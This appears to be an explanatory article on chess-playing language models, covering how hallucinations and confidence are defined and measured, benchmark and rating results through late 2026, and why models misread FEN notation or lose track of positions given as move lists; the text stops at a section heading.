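# Reliability of AI models on chess and other puzzles with checkable answers

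## What counts as a hallucination when the answer can be checked?

A language model, which is a neural network that continues text, sometimes gives false answers that read like true ones. These are usually called hallucinations. In most subjects, it takes someone who knows the field to tell whether an answer is false, but a program can check the answers to some puzzles. It can test whether a chess move is legal, or whether a completed Sudoku grid repeats a digit. Even when a program can show that an answer is wrong, people can still disagree about which kinds of wrong answers should be called hallucinations.

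### How a language model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes fluent but wrong output to this mechanism, because the model predicts plausible continuations instead of retrieving verified facts.

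In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built a small model for explaining chess. They found that its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) represented the names of squares inconsistently, so they added a dedicated token for each of the 64 squares and 12 piece types.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then adjust it in later stages, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, for puzzles and mathematics, from a program that checks the final answer. This kind of training helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

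### A chess position written as text

Chess players name the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8, counting from White's side. Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN) packs a whole position into one line. Here is the part of a FEN line that places the pieces in a very simple position:

`6k1/5ppp/8/8/8/8/8/4R1K1`

The board part of a FEN line runs from row 8 down to row 1, with a slash between rows. Digits count empty squares, capital letters stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's. In row 8, `6k1` means six empty squares, Black's king on g8 and one more empty square. In row 7, `5ppp` puts black pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and in row 1, `4R1K1` puts White's rook on e1 and king on g1. A full FEN line also records whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available and a few counters.

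It is White's turn, and moving the rook from e1 to e8 is checkmate. A chess book would print the move as Re8#, but chess programs mostly use UCI, a plainer format that gives only the starting and ending squares, e1e8. From e8 the rook attacks along row 8 and checks the king on g8. Black cannot capture the rook, because the king is two squares away and the pawns capture in the other direction. Black cannot block the check either, because the only square between the rook and the king is f8, and pawns cannot move backwards to it. The king cannot escape, because its own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7, and the rook covers f8 and h8 (its line reaches h8 once the king leaves g8). Players call this a back-rank mate, and most beginners learn it early.

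The rules alone settle this position. In most positions they settle only which moves are legal, and the question of which legal move is best goes to an engine, a chess program such as Stockfish that is far stronger than any human. An engine searches through possible continuations and scores the position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, a benchmark in which language models play full games, convert that score *c* into an estimated chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

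$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right)$$

The conversion matters because a pawn is not always worth the same. Slipping from one pawn ahead to level costs about 9 percentage points, while slipping from ten pawns ahead to nine costs about 1. A move that loses at least 10 points is an inaccuracy, at least 20 a mistake and at least 30 a blunder. (Not everywhere, though. Bhaskar and colleagues apply the word "mistake" from 10 points up.)

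Playing strength has its own scale, the Elo rating. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A rating lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players, so Lichess and Chess.com ratings are not interchangeable.

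### One position, four failures

Suppose the task is to give White's best move in the position above. A model can go wrong in at least four ways.

The model answers only "king g1 to f2", a legal move that misses the mate. Black replies by pushing the h-pawn to h6, which gives the king an escape square on h7, and White no longer has an immediate win. An answer key scores the move zero, but a win-percentage measure could count it as a fairly small mistake, since White still has a rook against three pawns.

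The model answers "rook e1 to d8", which is impossible because rooks move only along rows and columns, and e1 and d8 share neither. A rook on d8 would be checkmate, though, and in UCI notation the answer differs from the right one by a single character.

The model correctly answers "rook e1 to e8" but explains that the king cannot flee to f8 because White's bishop on c5 guards that square. There is no bishop on the board, and the rook guards f8 by itself. A program that checks only the move marks this answer correct.

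The model answers "king g1 to f2" again, and this time adds that it is the best move with 100 percent certainty. The move is no worse than before, but the added claim is false.

Three of these answers give a wrong move, and the one with the invented bishop does not. For checkable tasks, a workable definition of a hallucination is a plausible statement or move, offered as correct, that is false or breaks the rules of the task. The impossible rook move, the invented bishop and the king move given with certainty all fit this definition. The missed mate is an ordinary error, because the move was weak but the answer made no false claim. The boundary is a little soft, since anyone who answers a request for the best move implies that the answer is the best move.

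### Why sources draw the line in different places

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also treat hallucinations as a special case of errors; a misspelling, for instance, is an error but not a hallucination. Their later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods, but avoids having to classify the hard cases by proving its results about errors in general. Other researchers have tried to define the boundary between hallucinations and other errors, and their definitions differ.

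Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and they count a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. A bare wrong answer therefore qualifies. They then repeat the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. If every variant fails and no response expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". If every variant fails but some responses express doubt, they do not count the case as a hallucination. Trying another rephrasing can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, though in practice the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

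*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the prompt (an "intrinsic" hallucination) or with the training data (an "extrinsic" one). It treats falsehood itself as a separate problem, called factuality. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but is not a hallucination in this sense.

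*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) splits chess comments into small factual statements and tests each with chess tools. In one example, a plausible-sounding comment claims that a queen move to e4 centralizes the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The move does centralize the queen, but the queen does not attack b4 from e4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. The paper sorts such failures into board comprehension, legality, quality evaluation, tactical reasoning and a residual class.

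None of these three papers discusses the back-rank position, but their definitions apply to it readily enough:

| Answer | Kim and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Hebbar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mate | Hallucination | Ordinary error | No claim to test |
| Impossible rook move | Hallucination | Hallucination, if the rules of chess count as training data | Legality error |
| Invented bishop | None, since the answer is right | Intrinsic hallucination: it contradicts the FEN | Board comprehension error |
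| Certain king move | Hallucination | Hard to place | Quality evaluation error |

The invented bishop is the clearest fabrication of the four, but a definition based on the final answer would not count it as a hallucination.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group set out to measure. The term took hold in work on summarization and translation, where output could be unfaithful to a source text. Definitions shifted when models began answering open questions with no source text, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines hallucination broadly, as any response outside the set of acceptable answers, so every wrong answer counts. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks*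 (2025) counts only statements made without qualifying language, but includes those that an expert judges merely unverified.

People who build chess benchmarks often have a more practical worry. An illegal move stops the game, and their harness (the program that presents the position and reads the reply) has to handle it. Kolasani and colleagues give a model three attempts at a valid action, then declare the game lost and count it as a failure to follow instructions. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) groups illegal moves and unreadable replies as parse failures and reports a "sanity" score, which is one minus their share of all positions. *ChessArena* (2025) counts illegal moves and unreadable replies separately. The same rook move to d8 can therefore be classed as a hallucination, a failure to follow instructions or a parse failure, depending on the paper.

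Researchers know that the term "hallucination" is used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

### Three senses of confidence

If a hallucination has to be confident, it matters what confidence is, and the word covers three different things.

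One sign of a model's confidence is its tone. "Clearly", "this wins by force" and statements with no hedge sound certain, while "probably" and "I think" do not. How certain an answer sounds also depends partly on the reader. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages and asked them for a lower and an upper bound on how likely the model seemed to consider each answer to be right. For English, the average gap between the bounds was about 23 percentage points, and Japanese speakers read high-certainty wording as less certain than speakers of the other languages did. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer whether or not it was accurate.

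A model may also state a percentage, such as the "100 percent" attached to the king move. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of the text, even though it looks like a measurement. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether such a number only reflects the probabilities behind the answer or a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

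The last is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. For multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues take the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose the options are rook to e8, king to f2, rook to e7 and rook to d1, and the model gives their letters probabilities of 0.36, 0.48, 0.04 and 0.02 (invented numbers). These sum to 0.90, so the king move gets 0.48/0.90, or about 53%. The model can choose that move at 53% and still write that it is "100 percent certain", without any hedging words.

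The calculation is harder without fixed options. A move may take several tokens, whose probabilities must be multiplied, and the probability of one move is split among spellings such as "Re8", "e1e8" and "rook to e8". *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways of computing the quantity, some of which correct for length. If the model writes a reasoning trace that ends "so the move is king to f2", almost all the probability will then fall on that move, however poor the argument was. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so researchers often ask the same question many times and count the answers, and 17 identical moves out of 20 become 85%. Any of these figures is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that turn out right.

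### Why chess

Chess is useful for studying hallucination mainly because its rules are exact. A few lines of code can check whether a piece stands on c5, whether it attacks f8, and whether a move is legal.

A modern chess engine is a nearly perfect judge of move quality. Bhaskar and colleagues note that its verdicts can be treated as an oracle, given enough search. But its ratings of borderline moves are open to dispute. Hebbar and colleagues excluded 60 of their 325 test moves from their scoring of good and bad moves because the engine rated them inaccuracies, a category in which human annotators routinely disagree with the engine, often for sound practical reasons.

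New positions are also easy to generate, so a model can't easily succeed by recalling answers from its training. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, consists of 100 positions that appear in no other source. A program plays the first six moves of a game at random and lets Stockfish, set to a random strength, play the rest. Full-strength Stockfish then looks for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed, and a filter removes obvious captures. This process yielded about one usable position per five games. The model receives the FEN line and must return four characters, such as e1e8, that match the key. Epoch AI acknowledges that chess has little broader significance, but values the puzzles as an inexpensive test of planning and spatial reasoning.

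Centuries of annotated games and textbooks, and now online videos and streams, give researchers expert explanations to compare with a model's. Models can also learn from this material how a chess explanation sounds, which is a different skill from knowing where the pieces are. Some of this commentary can't be checked. A tool can check whether a bishop is on c5, but not whether a queen is on her "most active" square, and Hebbar and colleagues exclude claims of the second kind from their count of factual errors.

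## How well do language models play chess now?

In late 2026, the strongest general-purpose language models play full games of chess with almost no illegal moves, at about the level of a good club player. In 2025, most models could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. A precise rating for current models is harder to give, because published ratings of a single model can differ by more than 1,000 points.

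The early surprise, in 2023, was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. Shown the moves of a game in the format of a printed game record, it could carry on playing, though *ChessArena* cites an analysis that put this down to memorised patterns. A year later, Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reported how ten models did on 1,000 puzzles from Lichess. The best of them, GPT-4o, solved 50.1% and gave an illegal move in 12.7%. Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave an illegal move in 46.4%. (The sample prompt asks for White's best move in a position where it is Black's turn, so the models may not deserve all of the blame.)

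### Games against a random player

Kolasani and colleagues deliberately tested language models against a weak opponent. More than 50 models each played 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, a model can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It does not see earlier moves. It has at most ten exchanges with the test harness to produce a move, and a game that reaches 100 moves is a draw.

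The main score combines wins and losses:

$$\text{Win/Loss} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{games}}\right)+\frac{1}{2}$$

A model that draws every game scores 50%, which makes middling scores look better than they are. One version of GPT-4o scored about 48% against an opponent that moved at random, drawing 90% of its games. Its games lasted an average of 195 half-moves out of the 200 allowed (a half-move is one player's turn), and it almost never found a checkmate.

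The way the games ended is more informative than the score:

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model lost by failing to give a valid move or action | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player gave checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model gave checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |

The random player hardly ever won on the board. Nearly all of the models' losses came when the harness stopped the game, either for repeated invalid attempts or because the exchanges ran out. The first row therefore counts garbled replies and delays in moving as well as illegal moves, so it can't serve as an illegal-move rate. Overall results were also slightly worse than these averages suggest, because more than ten other models scored zero.

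Kolasani and colleagues also graded individual moves with Stockfish. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its turns and played the engine's first choice on 4.1%. The reasoning model o4-mini, set to medium effort, blundered on 4.2% and played the engine's first choice on 19.5%. (The effort setting controls how much a reasoning model writes before it answers.) OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games.

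A few of the better models went on to play Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to a Chess.com rating of roughly 250, and each further level adds 125. The researchers estimated each model's rating by finding the one at which the Elo formula gives an expected total score equal to the model's actual total. The highest result was 758, for o3 at low effort, which is only slightly above the average for Chess.com players. The researchers did not test o3 at medium effort against Dragon 1, so a 2025 model could probably have done better than 758.

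Small changes to the set-up affected the results substantially. When the researchers removed the two request actions and put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, o4-mini's result at low effort against the random player rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's result from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. Some of this is noise, since each setting had only 30 games, but a jump from 73% to 97% is unlikely to be luck.

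### An engine set to amateur level

*ChessArena*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, tested language models against Maia-1100, a chess program trained to play the moves that human amateurs would play and rated about 1600 on Lichess. Games against Maia-1100 can show how a model compares with people, which games against a random opponent cannot. In more than 800 games among 13 language models and a few reference players, no language model beat Maia-1100.

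The games had four modes. In Bullet, the model must answer without written reasoning. Blitz lets ordinary models reason first, and Standard requires reasoning models to reason first. In Blindfold, the model receives only the moves so far, as a conversation, and must work out the position. Most models did best in Blitz or Standard.

Most of them were also given a list of legal moves, because the researchers found that they could not play effectively without one. On 1,000 test positions without the list, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.5%, GPT-4.1 71.6% in Blitz mode, and the small open model Qwen3-8B 9.8%. With the list in the prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 97.5%, so about one answer in forty was still not a legal move.

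o3 solved 55.6% of about 1,000 Lichess puzzles, where an answer counted only if every move matched the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the next-best language model, solved 14.0%, while the chess engine Maia-1100 solved 74.6%. These figures should be read with caution because the researchers capped reasoning models at 16,384 tokens per answer, far fewer than later tests have allowed.

*Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a 2025 blog post, describes one game against each major model. The blogger, who is rated about 2100 on Lichess, played all the games. Only o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through a full-length game without hallucinating, and both lost. DeepSeek-R1 didn't hallucinate either, but it was checkmated early. o4-mini played best, making nearly perfect moves for 15 turns before it hallucinated. One game per model is weak evidence, but much larger tests also show models opening well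 and then collapsing.

### Puzzles that people have also tried

Epoch AI has a direct comparison with human players for its 100 chess puzzles. Five people worked alone, without an engine, on 20 positions apiece:

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 | 3.2 minutes |
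| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 | 8 of 20 | 6.8 minutes |

Player E's rating comes from Chess.com and the others from the US Chess Federation. Player D accidentally saw an engine's solution to one puzzle, so Epoch AI left that puzzle out of the player's score. The human players scored between 40% and 75%, and their scores followed their ratings only loosely. Each puzzle is worth five percentage points, so the difference between players D and E is too small to be meaningful.

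When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model scored under 40%, which put it at the bottom of the small group of five human players. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, the highest of 55 models, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That score is not quite comparable with the human scores, because the people tried a harder subset of the puzzles, on which models score 5.4 points lower on average. Subtracting that difference puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about 59%, ahead of three of the five players and behind the other two.

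In October 2026 Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the puzzles and gave them its "Verified" verdict, with some criticisms. The first version used a language model to extract each answer, which caused a negligible number of errors. A more serious problem was that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets before submitting any move. The benchmark scored this as a failure, so a low score could mean that a model played badly or that it ran out of tokens.

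Epoch AI released version 2 of the test on 14 October and re-ran every model it could. A model now submits its move through a tool, and a program compares the move with the answer key. The model has a budget of a million output tokens per puzzle. If it reaches its own output limit first, the harness prompts it to continue, and if it uses up the whole budget, the harness prompts it to answer immediately. Epoch AI calls the new scores broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and it no longer shows the old scores, including the 64.0%.

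Epoch AI's answer key gives no credit for a second-best move. Bhaskar and colleagues used a more lenient measure, the share of positions in which the model's first move lowers its winning chances by less than 10 points. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.9%. On 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, they scored 89.0% and 86.8%. At that rate, even Gemini would play a move that fails this test about once in nine moves, or four or five times in a 40-move game.

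### Models against each other in 2026

The largest recent set of games between language models comes from Game Arena, which the data-science platform Kaggle runs with Google DeepMind. Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition in August 2025. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess table, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) described a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, so Google is praising its own models on a platform it helps run. However, the scores come from wins and losses, and Gemini models also top the separate leaderboard discussed below.

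In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), eleven models each played 40 games against every other model, half of them as White. On every turn, a model received the position in FEN notation and the complete list of moves so far, but no list of legal moves and no tools. If its move was illegal, the model was told so without a reason and could try three more times before it lost the game.

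The ratings set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 0. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest rating at 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (1297), o3 (1009), GPT-5.2 (933), Grok 4 (773) and Claude Opus 4.5 (236). Gemini 3 Pro's lead over o3 implies that it would score about 86% in games between them. The two Gemini models are too close to tell which is stronger, and so are o3 and GPT-5.2.

When the models chose their own openings, they all favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the ranking might have measured only how well each model knew that opening. To check, the researchers reran the tournament from 20 popular starting positions, each reached after one move by each side, and the ranking hardly changed.

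Illegal moves were closely tied to playing strength, with stronger models making fewer of them. The Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game for illegal or badly formatted moves, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. One common error was to leave the king in check. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of them came in the first half. Stockfish's evaluations showed a similar pattern, with the models roughly level in the opening and further apart in the middle of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings are part of the reason.

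### The strongest models at the end of 2026

Game Arena's published tournament stops at models from early 2026. A live leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer ones and ties its scale to chess programs of known strength. These are some of its entries as of November 2026:

| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
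| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −500 | −588 to −412 | 369 | 53.8% |

The first four intervals all overlap, so the order at the top could easily change with more games. It is much more certain that these models have passed Maia-1100, the amateur-level engine that no model could beat in ChessArena. On this scale, Maia-1100 is rated 1628 and the stronger Maia-1900 is rated 1816. Fifteen combinations of model and effort setting are rated above Maia-1900.

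Language models are still some way short of master strength. The leaderboard's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on the International Chess Federation (FIDE) scale. Bhaskar and colleagues give the median FIDE Master a Lichess blitz rating of 2470 and the median grandmaster 2730. Blitz and Classical are separate pools on Lichess, so this comparison is only approximate. Bhaskar and colleagues' chess-specific model, QUEEN, reached 2697, but it has a chess network built into it.

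The oddest entry is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is still the highest-rated model that doesn't reason before answering, three years after its release. Its rating is slightly above that of GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort (1587, with overlapping intervals). General ability clearly isn't enough for chess strength, since much more capable models do terribly when they have to answer without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 has a rating of 7 in that mode, though from only nine games.

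A model near the top of the scale can also follow the rules perfectly and still play badly. GPT-5 at medium effort made no illegal first attempts in 22 games, but its rating is only 1085.

### One model, ratings from 1149 to 2201

Gemini 3.1 Pro has received very different chess ratings in 2026. The lowest comes from the site ChessBench, as reported in *ChessBench* (2026), a commentary generated by Anthropic's Claude. Another comes from a leaderboard whose results The Aggregate Digest listed in April.

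| Source | Rating | Scale | Effort | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChessBench* | 1149 | Its own | Not stated | Not stated |
| The Aggregate Digest | 1874 | AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning) | Not stated | Not stated |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 2037 | Lichess Classical | Medium | 60 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | 2178 | Lichess Classical | High | 18 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | 2201 | Lichess | High | 32 |

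Differences in rating scales alone can produce gaps this large. OpenAI's o3 is rated 758 in LLM Chess (at low effort), 1009 in Game Arena, 1334 on the Lichess-based leaderboard and 1948 in ChessArena. ChessArena starts every player at 1500, and a player that moves at random finished at 1524, whereas the Lichess-based leaderboard fixes its random player at 400. Although o3's ratings on these two scales differ by about 600 points, its distance from Maia-1100, which plays like a human amateur, is nearly the same in ChessArena (272 points) and on the leaderboard (294 points).

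Penalties for illegal moves can push a rating down too. ChessBench reports a "coherence" score, which is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.810, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. (The commentary gives 8.5% as the limit for "the best model", but that figure belongs to GPT-5.4, which leads on coherence and not on rating.)

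This is close to equivalent to the 99.5% of legal first attempts that the Lichess-based leaderboard shows for the same model at medium effort, though it sounds much worse. If each move has a 99.5% chance of being legal, the chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one is $0.995^{40}$, or about 82%. Multiplying by 0.995 again gives a coherence of 0.81. This calculation simplifies by treating every move as equally risky, when illegal moves are more common late in the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro may well break the rules about equally often in both tests, with the scores differing because the tests handle illegal moves differently.

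If an illegal move loses the game on the spot, as the commentary assumes, a model that slips in 19% of its games can never score more than 81%. By the Elo formula, that caps its lead over its opponents at

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.81}{0.19} \approx 252 \text{ points}$$

How much forfeits lower the model's rating depends heavily on the strength of its opponents. Against opponents rated, say, 900, it could not get far past 1150 even if it played the rest of its games like a grandmaster. Against opponents of its own strength, the same forfeits would lower its rating by only about 67 points.

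Reasoning effort can matter even more. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of 3.1, is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium, and the intervals are far apart. The same change of setting changes Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating by only 141 points. If ChessBench ran the model at a low setting, that could explain much of the gap, but the commentary doesn't give the setting.

The small number of games is the least serious of these problems. The 2201 rating from Bhaskar and colleagues is based on 32 games spread over eight engines, so it could easily be off by more than 100 points in either direction, but not by 1,000.

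These explanations do not account for all the differences between ratings. Bhaskar and colleagues rate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while the Lichess-based leaderboard rates it at 1587, with an upper limit of 1758, even though both ran it at high effort and tie their ratings to Lichess. ChessBench's ratings are also not always lower than the leaderboard's. ChessBench rates GPT-5.5 at 1119, only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, while no setting of GPT-5.5 gets above 523 on the leaderboard.

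The remaining differences between results are probably due to the harness, meaning the wording of the prompt, what the model sees of the game, and how many retries it gets. According to the commentary on ChessBench, 8% of Claude Opus's moves are legal when it isn't given a list of legal moves, and 73% are when it is. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, no version of Claude Opus falls below 85%. A gap that wide must come from how the two tests present the game or count the moves.

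## Why do models lose track of the board?

A language model can receive a chess position as a FEN line, which it has to decode to find where the pieces stand, or as a list of moves, which it has to follow to work out the current position. Models make mistakes with both forms, for partly different reasons. Even a model that starts with the right position can lose track of a piece when it calculates a move or two ahead.

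### Reading a FEN line

A tokenizer's fragments are ones that are common in ordinary writing, and they rarely match the squares of a chessboard. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) includes an example from the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. White's back row in the example is `R4RK1`, and with the slash before it the tokenizer makes four tokens:

| Token | Meaning |
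|---|---|
| `/R` | The previous row ends, and a rook stands on a1 |
| `4` | Four empty squares, b1 to e1 |
| `RK` | A rook on f1 and the king on g1 |
| `1` | An empty square, h1 |

None of these tokens names a square. To place the king, the model has to recognise that this is the last of the eight rows and add 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 to reach the seventh column, g. The same tokenizer turns three neighbouring white pawns into the single token `PPP`. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that in Llama, Meta's family of open models, a black pawn next to a black king becomes the single token `pk`.

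A mistake in adding up the squares in a row shifts every later piece in that row. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of chess questions, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5. One row of the position was `p2bp1Np`, which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 placed the knight on f6, where it would be without the `1` that marks an empty square. It then described the black queen attacking straight down the f-file, when the real attack ran diagonally through g6.

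People who build dedicated chess networks avoid the problem by changing the notation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) writes each empty square as a dot, so the board always takes 64 characters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) fits the network's tokens, positional encoding and output to the geometry of the board. This design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, but the gain can't be attributed to the tokens alone because other parts of the design changed too.

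Awkward tokens seem to explain little of the problem in general-purpose models. In *SEAM*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reran their multiple-choice chess questions on a large Qwen2.5 model with a tokenizer modified to give each piece its own token. Accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suspect that the cleaner tokens helped, but that the gain was cancelled out because the model had learned in training to read two adjacent pawns as the single token `PP` and had less practice with two separate `P` tokens.

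The same researchers also showed models the positions as pictures instead of FEN. GPT-5 scored 71.0% with text and 74.6% with pictures. Models misread pictures too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FEN, but if FEN were the main obstacle, the gap should be much larger.

### Reconstructing a position from moves

Here is the start of a game in UCI notation, five moves by each side:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 g8f6 b1c3 b8c6 f1c4 f6e4 c3e4 d7d5`

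What stands on e4 now? One way to find out is to search backwards:

1. The last move to touch e4 is c3e4, so e4 holds whatever came from c3.
2. The last move to touch c3 before that is b1c3, so the piece came from b1.
3. No earlier move touches b1, where White has a knight at the start of the game.

The answer is a white knight, although the list doesn't identify any knights or mark captures. Black's knight took a pawn on e4, and White's knight then took Black's knight.

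Suppose that a model loses track of the second of these captures, c3e4, and White then retreats a bishop with c4d3. In the model's record, the last move to touch e4 is f6e4, made by the black knight that started on g8. The move e4f2 then looks excellent for Black, because the knight would take a pawn and attack both the queen on d1 and the rook on h1. But the move is illegal, since the piece on e4 is a white knight. Black's natural move is d5e4, taking that knight with a pawn. The same lapse also leaves the white knight on c3 in the model's record, although it has moved, so more mistakes are likely.

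Some moves change squares that the text doesn't mention. When White castles with e1g1, a rook also moves from h1 to f1. A capture *en passant* removes a pawn from a square where the capturing pawn neither starts nor lands. In the notation used in chess books, "Nxe4" shows that a knight captured on e4 but omits its starting square, so the reader has to work out which knight moved and which square is now empty.

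### Internal boards in networks trained on games

Nobody programs such a search into a language model, so researchers asked whether a network could learn to keep track of the board just by predicting the next move in game records.

Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 23,000 games retold in English sentences. They had it write more than 150,000 moves, linked the squares that these moves connected, and used a layout program to arrange them. The result looked much like a chessboard, with the a-file on one side and the h-file on the other. The model never moved a piece off the board, but it made some illegal moves. Such a map shows which squares lie near each other, but not whether the model knows what stands on them in a particular game.

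In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested that more directly. They trained a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, in which every layer lets each token draw on all the tokens before it. Because their tokenizer treated each square name as one token, they could give the model a game followed by a starting square, such as f1, and check whether the next square it predicted was a legal destination for the piece there. With enough training games, the model usually predicted a legal square.

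Later studies tested whether networks represent the board internally. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers after a given move. The probes recovered the board with few errors. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that even simple linear probes worked if they labelled discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In 2024 Adam Karvonen found a similar internal board in a small network trained to predict chess game records one character at a time.

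A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not necessarily that the network has worked out the board or uses it. A powerful probe could itself compute the board from a stored list of moves, so researchers prefer simple ones. To test whether the network uses the information, Li and Karvonen both altered its internal numbers to represent a different position. The predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that these networks use their boards.

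The boards inside these networks may still be incomplete or inconsistent. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who argue that a network can predict very well even when its predictions imply an incoherent world. The networks in these experiments were also small and trained only on games, so the results don't show whether a general-purpose model has an equally good internal board.

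### What a network can compute in one pass

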